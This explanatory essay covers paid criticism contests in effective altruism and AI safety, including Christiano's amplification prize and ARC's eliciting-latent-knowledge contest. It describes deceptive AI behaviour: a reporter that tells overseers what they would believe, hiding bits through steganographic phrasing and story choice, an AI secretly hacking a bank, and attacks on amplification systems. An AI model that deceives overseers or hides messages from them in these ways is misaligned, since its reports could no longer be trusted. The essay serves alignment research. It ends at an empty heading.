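# Paying for criticism: contests and bounties in effective altruism and AI safety

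## Why anyone would pay to be criticized

Since 2018, funders and researchers in effective altruism and AI safety have offered money for arguments that they are wrong. Some offers covered a single technical idea, while others invited anyone to criticize a whole movement. The sponsor is often the target of the criticism and sometimes its judge.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per unit of money or time. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, describes it as combining "compassion and care with evidence and reason". Shultz (2026) quotes this description while attacking the movement in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. Much of EA's early work compared charities that fight poverty and disease. Many members now think protecting the long-run future matters most,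 a view they call longtermism, and they see AI as one of the main dangers.

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system do what its developers or users intend. Developers train these systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out every rule, so a system can do well in training and still pursue something nobody asked for. In 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and the company had to bring in outside investigators. Researchers work on the problem by writing alignment proposals, which suggest methods for getting the intended behavior. Many proposals concern systems more capable than any that exist, so they can't be tested yet, and a good written objection may be the only check available.

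One foundation pays for a large part of both fields. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies partly on guesswork, estimates that Coefficient made $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025. The next largest funder on the list directed $60 million. In global health, the charity evaluator GiveWell announced that Coefficient would set aside $175 million in 2026 for the programs GiveWell recommends. Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI called in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, also runs on a $36 million Coefficient grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

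More donors may be coming. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, about $112 billion at the price of its stock market debut. But the amount depends on the value of a company that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinize, and the money did not exist for most of the period since 2018.

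The people in these fields are as concentrated as the money. They publish on the EA Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, comment on each other's posts, and meet at the same conferences. Anyone who posts a harsh review of a project on these forums can expect its staff, and probably its funder, to read it.

### What a critic stands to lose

The case for paying critics is that other people get the benefit of their work. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on a program, and an outside researcher sees a one in ten chance that the analysis behind it contains a mistake whose correction would make the money go 5 percent further. Checking is then worth $50,000, on average, to the people the program serves. It would take the researcher three weeks, or about $6,000 in lost pay. The check is clearly worth doing, but the researcher would lose that pay to benefit strangers.

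The funder may also take the criticism badly. In *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, Ozzie Gooen asks whether an employee's honest critique is worth a roughly 3 percent chance of resentment from management. For a researcher who hopes for $300,000 in grants over the coming decade, a 3 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of $9,000, which is more than the cost of the three weeks. A one in three chance at a $20,000 prize would cover the time, but not the time and the risk together, and the risk grows as the number of funders shrinks.

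EA's best-known criticism contest started from this reasoning. In March 2022, Lizka, finm and jtm (2022) wrote in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* that they expected "good criticism to be undersupplied relative to its real value". In June the same three people, now writing under their full names, explained why in *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022). They observed that checking someone else's facts earns little glory. They also argued that criticism has to give nonprofits some of the information that prices provide elsewhere, because a nonprofit can keep raising money while achieving little, whereas a company that makes no profit eventually fails. And they worried that a growing movement would become deferential, with members keeping quiet because each underestimated how many others shared their doubts.

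There is decent anecdotal evidence that lack of time keeps people from writing criticism. Within three weeks of the June announcement, abrahamrowe posted *Critiques of EA that I want to read* (2022), a long list of criticisms that included some the author would have liked to write but had no time for. Science has a similar shortage of reviewers. Most journals do not pay researchers to review papers before publication, and reviewing does little for their careers. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) cites figures from the reviewing platform Publons showing that editors sent 1.9 invitations for each reviewer they secured in 2013 and 2.4 in 2018.

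The risk to a career is harder to establish. Gooen, who has worked as a funder and still finds other funders unnerving, writes that upsetting one "can feel like a lifetime ban" from senior positions in the movement, and that the people best placed to criticize generally stay quiet. One commenter on his post reports speaking to many people who find longtermism implausible but have decided it would not be smart to say so, which the commenter considers rational. Another, who runs a blog called *Ineffective Altruism*, reports close to the opposite, with invitations to speak, careful readers, and more tolerance than in many other communities. A contributor to *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* argued that people overestimate both the odds that a funder will punish them and the size of the loss. All of this is testimony, as Gooen says of his own post. It is also incomplete, because critics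 silenced by fear are the least likely to comment.

In a comment on the June announcement of the 2022 contest, QixiSail asked the organizers how they planned to prevent backlash, given that so many decisions in EA run through personal networks. Moorhouse replied that the best plan would depend on the case, and offered help from the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team or private delivery of a criticism. Entrants could also stay anonymous. A contest can do little more than this, because a prize rewards the critic without reducing the funder's power over them.

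Not everyone agrees that criticism is scarce. In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2022, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander counted 147 posts on the EA Forum under the tag for criticism of EA, and noted that many of the site's most popular posts were attacks on the movement. Elmore (2024), in *Criticism is sanctified in EA*, argued that criticism should have to justify itself like any other activity, and quoted Lizka Vaintrob herself as saying, two years after the contest, that appreciation for people who do things is often scarce. A commenter on Elmore's post thought that the locally powerful get too little criticism and that ordinary members trying to do a good job get far too much.

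The commenter seems closest to the truth. Vague or familiar criticism takes little effort to write and offends nobody in particular, so there is plenty of it. In *Motivation gaps*, titotal (2024), a self-described critic of EA, concedes that much of what other critics produce is hostile or lazy. A judge in the 2022 contest reports in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that most entrants made the same points. The undersupply argument predicts a shortage of slow, specific criticism by people who know the subject and need the goodwill of those they criticize. A sponsor who wants this kind of criticism has to design the offer so that it does not simply buy more of the other kinds.

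### What a sponsor has to decide

Most offers are either contests or bounties. In a contest, judges rank the entries submitted by a deadline and award money to the best. A bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who meets a stated condition, such as showing a specific fault. Sponsors of either kind have six other choices to make.

1. What people may criticize. The target can be one document or an entire movement, and it may have a say. ERROR, a program at the University of Bern that pays investigators to find mistakes in published papers, asks the authors' permission first. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reported in 2024 that it had selected 134 papers and that only 17 authors had agreed.
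2. Who may enter. An open call reaches people the sponsor has never heard of. Anonymous entry lowers the career risk, though an anonymous critic also gives up the credit.
3. What counts as success. The condition might be a proven error, a changed mind, or a piece of writing that a panel admires.
4. Who judges. Moorhouse defended a panel of EA insiders on the ground that people with a lot of context can best spot an underrated critique. They also have the most to defend.
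5. When the money arrives. A grant pays before the work and a prize pays after it, so prize-seekers carry the risk of earning nothing. Several may also do the same work, a drawback that led one commenter on *I'll pay you a $1,000 bounty* to prefer grants in most cases. A retroactive prize goes to work its author has already published, without an application.
6. What the sponsor promises to do afterwards. It can promise nothing, or a written reply, or a decision by a certain date. Without some such promise, outsiders will struggle to find any uptake, meaning a change in a decision, estimate or practice that someone can trace to a criticism.

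A hypothetical case shows how much the third and fourth of these affect the criticism a funder receives. A foundation pays for after-school tutoring in one city and offers $10,000 for the best critique of the program. A former tutor knows that the attendance logs overstate teaching hours by 20%. She also suspects that the program's whole budget would do more good in health clinics. If the program's director is the judge, the tutor writes about the logs, which the director can fix quickly. If the judges are economists with no tie to the foundation, she writes about the clinics. If the foundation replaces the prize with a payment of $500 for each error found in its published spreadsheet, she checks the spreadsheet instead of writing either critique.

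The 2022 organizers ran into the same difficulty before their contest opened. In March, they wrote in their draft criteria that an ideal entry would be "critical". A commenter, Ardenlk, pointed out that an author might start out unsure whether some EA principle is sound, decide while writing that it is, and then have a reason to conclude the opposite. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, thought that unbiased questioning tends to be more useful than commissioned attack. Moorhouse agreed that the contest should reward the process rather than the verdict, but added that a convincing negative finding about a key claim is usually more informative than a confirmation. The June rules explicitly allowed an entry to win even if it checked an argument and found it sound.

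Part of that exchange concerned red teaming, a deliberate attempt to find the faults in a plan, argument or system. A red teamer builds the strongest reasonable case against the target, whatever their own view, and Vaintrob and colleagues asked entrants who did this to say so. The label keeps a one-sided essay from misleading readers, who otherwise couldn't tell whether the writer believed the case or had only taken it on as an exercise.

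### Five ways to spend the money

The simplest scheme is to publish one alignment proposal and pay for flaws in it. Critics then know exactly what to read. The proposal's author is often the person best able to judge an objection, and so has to concede a point before paying for it.

A sponsor can also pay for proposals that withstand known criticisms, instead of paying for the criticism itself. The sponsor publishes a set of counterexamples, each describing a possible, though perhaps unlikely, case in which a proposal fails. Entrants then try to devise a method that works in all of these cases.

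A judged essay contest, such as the 2022 EA contest with its planned $100,000 in prizes, has a broad target, and a panel decides which entries are good. It allows almost any kind of argument, but it also leaves the most to the judges' taste.

A sponsor can also state an estimate, such as the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by some date, and pay for arguments that change it. Only the sponsor can tell whether an argument changed their mind, so this test may be less strict than it sounds.

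The practice of paying for each demonstrated fault comes from software, where companies have long paid outsiders to report security holes. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a separate reward program for faults in its AI products, with rules on what is in scope and how much each finding earns. ERROR is based on the same model and, according to its University of Bern project page, pays more for more severe errors. Because critics must demonstrate a fault to be paid, judges have much less room to decide by taste.

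That strictness limits the criticism a sponsor can get, because the sponsor must decide what something is for before writing a test for its faults. Criticism within the framework accepts the target's aims and basic assumptions and disputes how people carry them out. Alexander's example is a critique arguing that Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform did much less good than the foundation's other work and went on too long. Foundational criticism disputes the aims or assumptions themselves. One example is the objection that EA treats people as separate individuals when they are interdependent, which a spreadsheet check or bug report would not produce.

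Writers disagree about which of the two kinds of criticism a sponsor finds harder to hear. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* argues that the movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, meaning small technical adjustments expressed in its own language, and resists "deep" criticism that calls for significant change or targets prominent figures. Alexander argues the reverse, that sweeping critiques are received politely while specific ones start fights because they imply that a particular person did a job badly. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "deep". The criminal justice critique stays within the movement's framework, but it could fairly be called "deep" too, because it challenged a decision by the movement's largest funder. An essay contest can in principle pay for either kind, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who welcomed the 2022 contest and its prize money, complained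 in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* that its terms mostly took the movement's core assumptions as given.

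## Paying for flaws in a single alignment proposal

In March 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his own plan for aligning AI was doomed. Entrants had six weeks to post a link under the announcement, *Prize for probable problems*. Christiano judged the entries himself and split the money among three people in May.

### Iterated amplification

The plan is called iterated amplification. Developers usually train a model by judging its answers, but this stops working once no person can judge them. Christiano wanted to strengthen the judge along with the model, in a repeating cycle.

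1. Start with a person and a weak model that answers simple questions roughly as the person would.
2. Give the person many copies of the model as assistants. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, hands these to the copies and combines the answers. The team can handle harder questions than the person or the model could alone. This step is amplification.
3. Train a new model to imitate the team's answers without consulting anyone. This step is distillation, and it produces a single model that is nearly as good as the team and much faster.
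4. Replace the old assistants with copies of the new model, and repeat.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a city should build a bridge. In an early round, they ask one copy of the model about traffic, another about cost and a third about flooding. Some rounds later, a single model can answer the bridge question directly, and the person can use copies of it to plan transport for the whole region.

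AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned in a similar way. It searched a small part of the tree of possible moves, trained a network to imitate the result of the search, and then used the network to search deeper. Christiano's cycle relies only on the judgment of the person and the assistants, because it has no rules like those that settle who won a game. The plan therefore depends on the person and the assistants keeping their good intentions through every round.

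Christiano wanted the model to be corrigible, rather than to have a complete account of human values. In *Corrigibility*, this means roughly that the model helps its users find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He hoped that if the person and all the assistants are corrigible, the team will be too, and so will the model that imitates it. He conceded that this does not follow automatically, since a giant organization of aligned members can still be unaligned.

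The proposal also has a security problem. Some message, perhaps a threat or a misleading argument, might turn the person against the user, and one corrupted assistant could pass it on to the rest. Christiano's defense, which he called security amplification, was to divide tasks so finely that each participant sees only a tiny message, drawn from a set small enough for testers to search for attacks. He guessed that a set of 100 million possible messages, the number of two-word phrases in a 10,000-word vocabulary, would probably be safe. All three winning entries bear on this defense.

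### What Christiano wanted to buy

A paper, a blog post or a piece of code could win, even if it was published before the announcement. Christiano would choose his favorites by "some process", which might mean delegating the decision, and he made "no promise that my decisions will be defensible". He also warned that the contest wasn't meant to be fair. He had never set out his ideas clearly, so even if they were badly wrong, a critic might struggle to explain why. If the contest produced no fatal objection, that would therefore have been very weak evidence for the plan, and Christiano said in advance that the contest wasn't meant to provide such evidence.

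The announcement already listed six groups of possible problems, and one more would have helped him little because it might have an easy fix. He wanted critics to raise a problem, try the natural repairs and show that those fail too. One bad case is enough to show that a step could go wrong, but it is much harder to argue that nobody will find a way around the problem, because the argument has to cover repairs that nobody has thought of yet.

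A commenter asked how anyone could establish that, and Christiano replied that he meant only informal reasoning toward an informal conclusion. He doubted that a mathematical proof would persuade on its own, because the problem can be translated into mathematics in so many ways. He also hoped that the extra expense of an aligned system would shrink toward zero as a share of the total as AI became more complex. Evidence that the extra expense would stay at, say, ten times the cost of the unaligned system would have qualified for the prize. He would have counted it as doom if the extra expense grew faster than the cost of the unaligned system.

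### Corrigibility in small pieces

Christiano paid $5,000 to Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. Dai begins with the example of a bilingual person who can translate a sentence well but can't explain how, because they can use that knowledge only when they see the whole sentence. A system that hands out the sentence in fragments loses this knowledge. Christiano had accepted that loss for translation.

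Dai argues that being helpful depends on the same kind of knowledge. To split up a request helpfully, a person has to guess what the user means, imagine what the user would object to, and weigh the request against keeping the user in control. People do this largely by instinct. An assistant that sees only fragments would take requests too literally and overlook ambiguity.

Dai then considers a repair, as Christiano had asked, in which the system could learn the missing skills from outside by reading or by questioning people. But learning from people in large chunks risks corrupting them and then learning from the corrupted versions, while learning in small chunks loses the information again. Dai also asks what the elaborate cycle would then add over training a model directly on the outside material.

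Much of the thread discusses an example in which a user asks an AI to make some money and the AI secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Dai counted this as a failure of corrigibility, while Christiano called it a failure of competence. In Christiano's view, the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hack because it expected the user to stop it. Dai concluded that he had seriously misunderstood the term and added a warning to the top of the post. Christiano took some of the blame, calling the post a fair response to his public writing and "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his current thinking.

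The objection holds against the broader meaning of corrigibility. Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors, and he was not optimistic about finding one that was already very competent at modeling users. He hoped instead for a core that never works against the user and becomes more competent with each round. This answer defends the plan by promising less, and Christiano accepted that an AI could meet the narrower standard and still make terrible mistakes, including moral ones. Dai still asked whether such a system could learn enough to be useful before a less careful competitor overtook it, and no one settled this in the thread.

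Armstrong (2018) criticized the same weakness in *The limits of corrigibility*, an entry that did not win a prize. He argued that the strong version of corrigibility makes no sense without a full understanding of human values, and is redundant once we have it. Christiano replied that if there is a useful concept here, nobody has defined it precisely yet.

### Attacking the whole through its parts

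Eric Langlois won $3,000 for part of a comment about security amplification. He argued that an attacker may be able to corrupt a system made up of assistants even if no small message can corrupt an individual assistant.

Langlois observed that Christiano's scheme for passing small messages is in general Turing complete, meaning that, given the right input, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Assistants could store the contents of a computer's memory in one message and the current position in another. He granted that a particular system built on the scheme might not be Turing complete, but systems tend to become so by accident. One instruction on ordinary processors, meant only for moving data, is enough to compute anything. In an attack called return-oriented programming, an intruder who can't add code to a program strings together fragments of the code already there. Langlois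 suspected that any version of Christiano's system useful enough to answer general questions would be open to a similar attack, with harmless assistants as the fragments.

William Saunders, who won the remaining prize, added a problem with accepting the weakness and hoping that dangerous inputs are rare or hard to find. Because the messages are small, no assistant sees enough to recognize an attack in progress. The design may therefore make the whole system less secure even though it makes each part more secure.

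Nobody in the thread rebutted this argument. One commenter called it very interesting, but thought that a separate point in the same comment, which Christiano did not pay for, rested partly on a misunderstanding. The argument still has a gap, because the ability to perform any computation does not by itself give an attacker control. A web browser, for example, runs programs written by strangers and mostly keeps them away from the user's files. A critic would also have to show that the system acts on the result as if it were its own conclusion. Langlois gave a good reason to expect trouble, and Christiano described it that way, as an "intuition pump" for why security amplification is probably harder than it looks.

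### A constraint in Christiano's own design

Saunders won $2,000 for a post that Christiano classed as summary or clarification rather than a new observation. People had been reading the plan in two ways. The natural reading was that the person spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and can look at as much of it as time allows. Saunders thought Christiano intended the other reading, in which security amplification limits the person to tiny messages.

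If the set of possible messages is finite and the person remembers nothing between messages, somebody could write down the person's reply to every message and use that lookup table instead of the person. Saunders's test was to imagine the whole system built from such a table. Anyone who doubts that the table-based system could do a task should also doubt that Christiano's system could. The AI would no longer learn to reason from people, who would instead have to work out explicitly how to reason, including about philosophy and corrigibility itself, so that the AI could learn from that.

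Saunders thought readers were becoming overconfident by combining evidence about two different systems. These readers found the natural version plausible, then took Christiano's confidence as further evidence for it, although his confidence was about the restricted version.

The distinction holds, and the lookup table follows from it. It is unclear whether the restricted system could still do useful work, but Christiano had some evidence that it could. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters tell a judge what a picture shows. Each backs up a claim with simpler ones ("it has pointy ears"), until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, so fragments might be enough for recognizing images. But three informal rounds are limited evidence, and the features of a picture are easier to describe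 than a user's wishes.

Paying for a summary made sense in a contest for fatal flaws because few people understood the proposal. Dai told Christiano that his writing was harder to understand than any other he had discussed at length online. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a long guide for readers at every level, includes a warning that it is a best guess and might be wrong.

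### What came of the prize

Christiano wrote that the process had helped clarify his thinking and shown him where to communicate better, but he did not name any part of the plan that he was giving up. He was more specific when asked during the contest which past arguments had moved him. He cited a comment that forced him to lower his overall goals for security amplification, and work by the researcher Jessica Taylor that left him very skeptical of one technique. Neither was a contest entry. The winning entries mostly sharpened worries from his own list, which already included the possibility that some parts of thinking are too big to learn safely and can't be safely split up.

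In an unpaid entry, one entrant warned that errors could build up over many rounds. If each round has a 1 percent chance of letting a dangerous mistake through, the chance of avoiding one for 100 rounds is only about 37 percent. The plan can stay safe indefinitely only if the error rate falls quickly enough from round to round, but nobody can test an early model on questions that will only arise much later. Christiano thought the entrant had the mechanism slightly wrong, but accepted that the plan needs guarantees about questions that can't yet be sampled. He said that avoiding irreversible mistakes might be the "diciest part of the scheme".

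After the prize, Christiano kept organizing his research around iterated amplification, and he expected almost all of the difficulty to lie in either amplification or distillation. By 2022 he was helping to run the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, which concerned a different problem and paid for proposals instead of objections. Dai's post has lasted better than most forum criticism, with later links from a July 2018 set of questions and answers about Christiano's agenda and a 2024 proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. The criticism had a traceable effect on how people described the plan, since Dai's correction and Saunders's distinction made it clearer what Christiano was claiming. There is no comparable evidence that a winning entry changed what he worked on.

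### Bounties on a conjecture

Dai and Christiano's thread had more than 100 comments, many about what a word meant. Using a mathematical conjecture avoids most disputes of that kind. In April 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study when two minds with different internal models can translate each other's concepts, offered $500 for a proof of one of their conjectures. They might pay part of the sum for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out anything similar.

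The conjecture concerns hidden quantities that explain what two sets of observations have in common. Suppose X is 500 rolls of a biased die, Y is another 500 rolls, and Λ is the bias. Λ is a *stochastic natural latent*, with error ε, if it meets these conditions:

- I(X; Y | Λ) ≤ ε. For someone who knows the bias, X says almost nothing more about Y.
- I(Λ; Y | X) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X | Y) ≤ ε. Either set of rolls reveals almost everything about the bias that both together would.

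Here I stands for shared information. A *deterministic natural latent* meets the first condition, but replaces the second with H(Λ | X) ≤ ε and H(Λ | Y) ≤ ε, where H stands for remaining uncertainty. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes this as the observations approximately determining the latent. The exact bias of the die fails this test because 500 rolls can't determine it to ten decimal places, but a rounded version might pass. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one with a similar error. Two or three times the original error would be acceptable, and anything much larger would be a judgment call.

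*The Plan*, their progress report for 2025, describes 2023 and 2024 as mostly devoted to natural latents. After four months they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, closed the bounty and joked that they would accept the $500. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen were about to try for the bounty when it closed, so they decided to study the published proof instead. They found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, as they report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The proof ignored a small leftover term in an approximation because the term vanishes as two probability distributions come together. But an earlier step shrank the probabilities at the same rate as the differences between them, so the term never became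 relatively small. Harwood and Gillen built a case in which a step that should have added little error multiplied it more than tenfold. Lorell then helped them find cases in which there was no upper limit on how much the error could be multiplied. Within days, Wentworth and Lorell put the chance of a fatal flaw in "a pretty big chunk of our theory" above 80 percent.

This is a very clear case of uptake, but the bounty did not pay for it. The bounty drew Harwood and Gillen to the problem but closed before they started. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, paid for Harwood's share of the work. They showed that the proof failed but did not refute the conjecture, which they still believed. In the simple cases they searched, the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times worse than the best stochastic one. They suggested that an automated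 theorem prover might settle the conjecture in a year or two.

Less than a year after the failed proof, in August 2026, Lorell worked with AI models to prove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The first version guaranteed only that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's, while the bounty had asked for a factor of two or three. Readers soon cut the figure to 96, and one showed that it can't go below 1.948. A second $500 bounty, on whether any two variables have a single best summary of the information they share, attracted a rough sketch of a counterexample. A reader was still asking about progress on it that August.

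Counterexamples now take little work to produce. In a comment on the new proof, a reader proposed a stricter version of the conjecture, in which the deterministic latent has to do at least as well as the stochastic one on the first condition. Another reader posted a refutation written by the AI model Claude Opus 5. In its example, X is a fair coin flip, Y is a copy of X that is sometimes wrong, and the stochastic latent reveals X with probability λ and otherwise stays blank. Any deterministic latent that satisfies the stricter rule then has at least 1/λ times as much error on the second condition as the stochastic one, so the gap grows without limit as λ shrinks. The reader who had proposed the stricter version agreed that it was false.

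## Paying for proposals that survive known counterexamples

In January 2022 Christiano reversed the roles in his 2018 prize, so that outsiders proposed solutions and the sponsor criticized them. His new organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published its objections to every solution it had thought of for a single problem, and offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposal that survived them all. ARC was about a year old and had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to find more through the contest.

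### The guarded diamond

ARC uses the name eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, for the problem of getting an AI system to tell people what it knows when they can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to run, so its owners train an AI to run it.

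The core of this AI is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions whose video they would rate highly. But a video of a safe diamond can come from a plan that stops the thief or one that lets the thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens. People watching the second video see only a diamond, but the predictor has to represent the photograph somewhere in its calculations to predict that video.

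Christiano and colleagues propose adding a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Nobody can reliably label the hard cases, so trainers can only use easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter's answers stay honest on harder ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and answers with that. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

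| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training covers only cases that people can judge correctly, and in those cases the answers are identical. If the labelers make mistakes, training favors the simulator, because the simulator copies their mistakes.

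### Builder and breaker

ARC's researchers treat the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which the method could fail, including how the predictor and the people there reason. The breaker also describes a dishonest reporter that the method could produce in that world. The builder can reply that the scenario is implausible or contradicts itself. If the reply fails, the builder has to find another method.

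The breaker's scenario can be unlikely, but the failure has to be clear. The AI must understand the question, know the right answer and give a plainly wrong one. ARC sets such strict rules because a method that works on human-level systems might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning. Looking for the worst case also lets researchers reject an idea without waiting for an experiment.

Christiano and colleagues play several rounds themselves. In one, the builder has a person operate the vault while trying to fool an observer, then trains the reporter on the operator's answers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws and the operator exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and believes the video. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives wrong answers in training, while the translator gives right ones.

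The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter passes training but misses an attack that relies on physics no person knows. So the builder has AI assistants teach people the physics first. The breaker answers that training a network may uncover facts about the world faster than any assistant can explain them. Explaining enough of them might then cost far more than the vault's AI did, and ARC wants a method that adds little to the cost.

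### How counterexamples set the price

Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry won if it handled every counterexample that ARC had described so far. It could win without solving the problem, because it only had to force the breaker to look for a new counterexample, even if the breaker then found one.

ARC listed nine features of a world in which ELK seems especially hard. For instance, the predictor's picture of the world may be so much larger than a person's that translating it takes an enormous amount of computation, while simulating a person takes little. The AI may be able to predict what people will believe about a question before it can work out the true answer. Tampering may leave no trace that any later action could reveal. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features, or show that some of them are impossible or can't occur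 together.

A proposal that met this standard earned $5,000. ARC would pay $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or could be refuted only with a new idea. It would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already had, and for entries that included a new counterexample or clarified the problem in some other way. ARC was willing to pay for ideas it already had because a major purpose of the contest was to get more people to understand the problem well enough to work on it.

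Prizes became harder to win as the contest went on. ARC began with retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000 for four people, and it added the counterexamples that defeated their proposals to its list. If several entries relied on one idea, ARC could post the idea with a counterexample that later entrants also had to address, so a proposal that would have won $5,000 one week could win nothing if it was submitted a week later.

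A prize for the person who submits a successful proposal can also miss people who helped them think of it. In a comment on *ELK first round contest winners*, a retroactive winner estimated that they would have been about half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. The winner suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money, and believed that ARC had done so.

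The contest also left out the step in ARC's game where the builder can dispute the breaker's scenario before anyone decides who won. Entrants could send a rough outline and ask for feedback, but once they had submitted an entry, ARC came up with the counterexample, judged whether it was new and set the payment. ARC had discretion over the awards and acknowledged that its rules were not "fully precise".

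### From hidden wording to hidden facts

The largest group of winning entries was based on a weakness in the human simulator. Two worlds can produce identical videos even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, while the translator gives different ones. A builder might therefore reward the reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state.

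ARC already had a counterexample to this type of proposal. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that a person would find believable. Its answers then vary a great deal but are uninformative. The best entries of this type got an honorable mention, worth $1,000.

The fix was to reward the reporter for giving useful answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes entries in which a second AI uses the reporter's answers to do some task, most often guessing the numbers inside the predictor. The better the second AI does, the more reward the reporter gets. True statements about the vault should help with the guess, while random ones should not, at least if the second AI has too little computing power to work backwards from them.

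The breaker replies with steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent one. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the vault contains the diamond" mean the same thing, so a reporter can send one bit of information by choosing between them. If it can phrase each answer in eight ways, a thousand answers carry 3,000 bits that a person would never notice. It can also encode information in its yes-or-no answers to questions on which people have no firm opinion. The reporter collects its reward and still tells people what they would believe anyway. Entries that failed against this counterexample also got only an honorable mention.

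Builders then tried to close these channels. Some stripped out the wording or limited the reporter to questions with few possible answers, such as yes or no. Many also required the answers to be consistent with one another. If one answer was that the thief left through the roof, another could not be that the roof hatch stayed shut, so the reporter could no longer use every answer to encode a separate bit.

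But the reporter could still encode the message in its choice among complete, self-consistent stories that fit the video. ARC's simplest example is the dark side of the moon. Nothing that happens there affects the vault, so the reporter can give any answer about it. A builder could ban questions about the moon, but the reporter has the same freedom inside the vault. Once people suspect that the video might be fake, it no longer settles what happened in the room. The thief may have worn gloves or not, come alone or with a partner, and put the diamond in a pocket or a bag. Twenty independent details like these allow about a million stories, so choosing one sends 20 bits. The reporter can also encode part of the message in its answer about whether anyone tampered with the camera.

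Entries that held up until this last counterexample won a full prize of at least $5,000. The reporter in it is as dishonest as the one that hid a message in its phrasing, but ARC paid because the breaker had to assume more to get there. A reporter can almost always rephrase a sentence, so the breaker needs no extra assumption to say that it can. To hide a message in a consistent story, the reporter has to find a story that fits everything a person could check and also spells out the message, which might take an impossible amount of computation. ARC could imagine worlds where a shortcut exists, but it counted the shortcut as a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption".

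This standard makes sense if the aim is to shrink the set of worlds in which a method fails, but it relies on the breaker's judgment of which assumptions are large. Some entrants wanted to penalize the reporter for consulting too many parts of the predictor, since the simulator and the translator need different parts. The counterexample to this idea had the same structure as one in the 2021 report but was technically different, and the Alignment Research Center found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such an entry should win. Most of these entries had other ingredients that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat, so the question rarely had to be settled.

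Sam Marks won $20,000, the most awarded for a single proposal, with a different test for the simulator. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a screen that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up in one attempt, half a second in the next, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. Each attempt differs very little from the last, and so do the translator's answers. The simulator's answer is that the diamond was stolen until the screen becomes too fast to see, when it suddenly changes to the diamond being safe, and a builder could penalize jumps like this.

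The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor but greatly changes its description of the world, so the translator's answers would also change abruptly. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoids this problem.

Other winners wanted to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. They hoped that a reporter that started out honest would need only a small update each time to stay honest, and ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. The breaker imagined a predictor that adopts an entirely new way of predicting the world. An honest reporter would then need a new part to translate it, and adding a human simulator for that part might be easier than extending the honest translation.

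### Results and complaints

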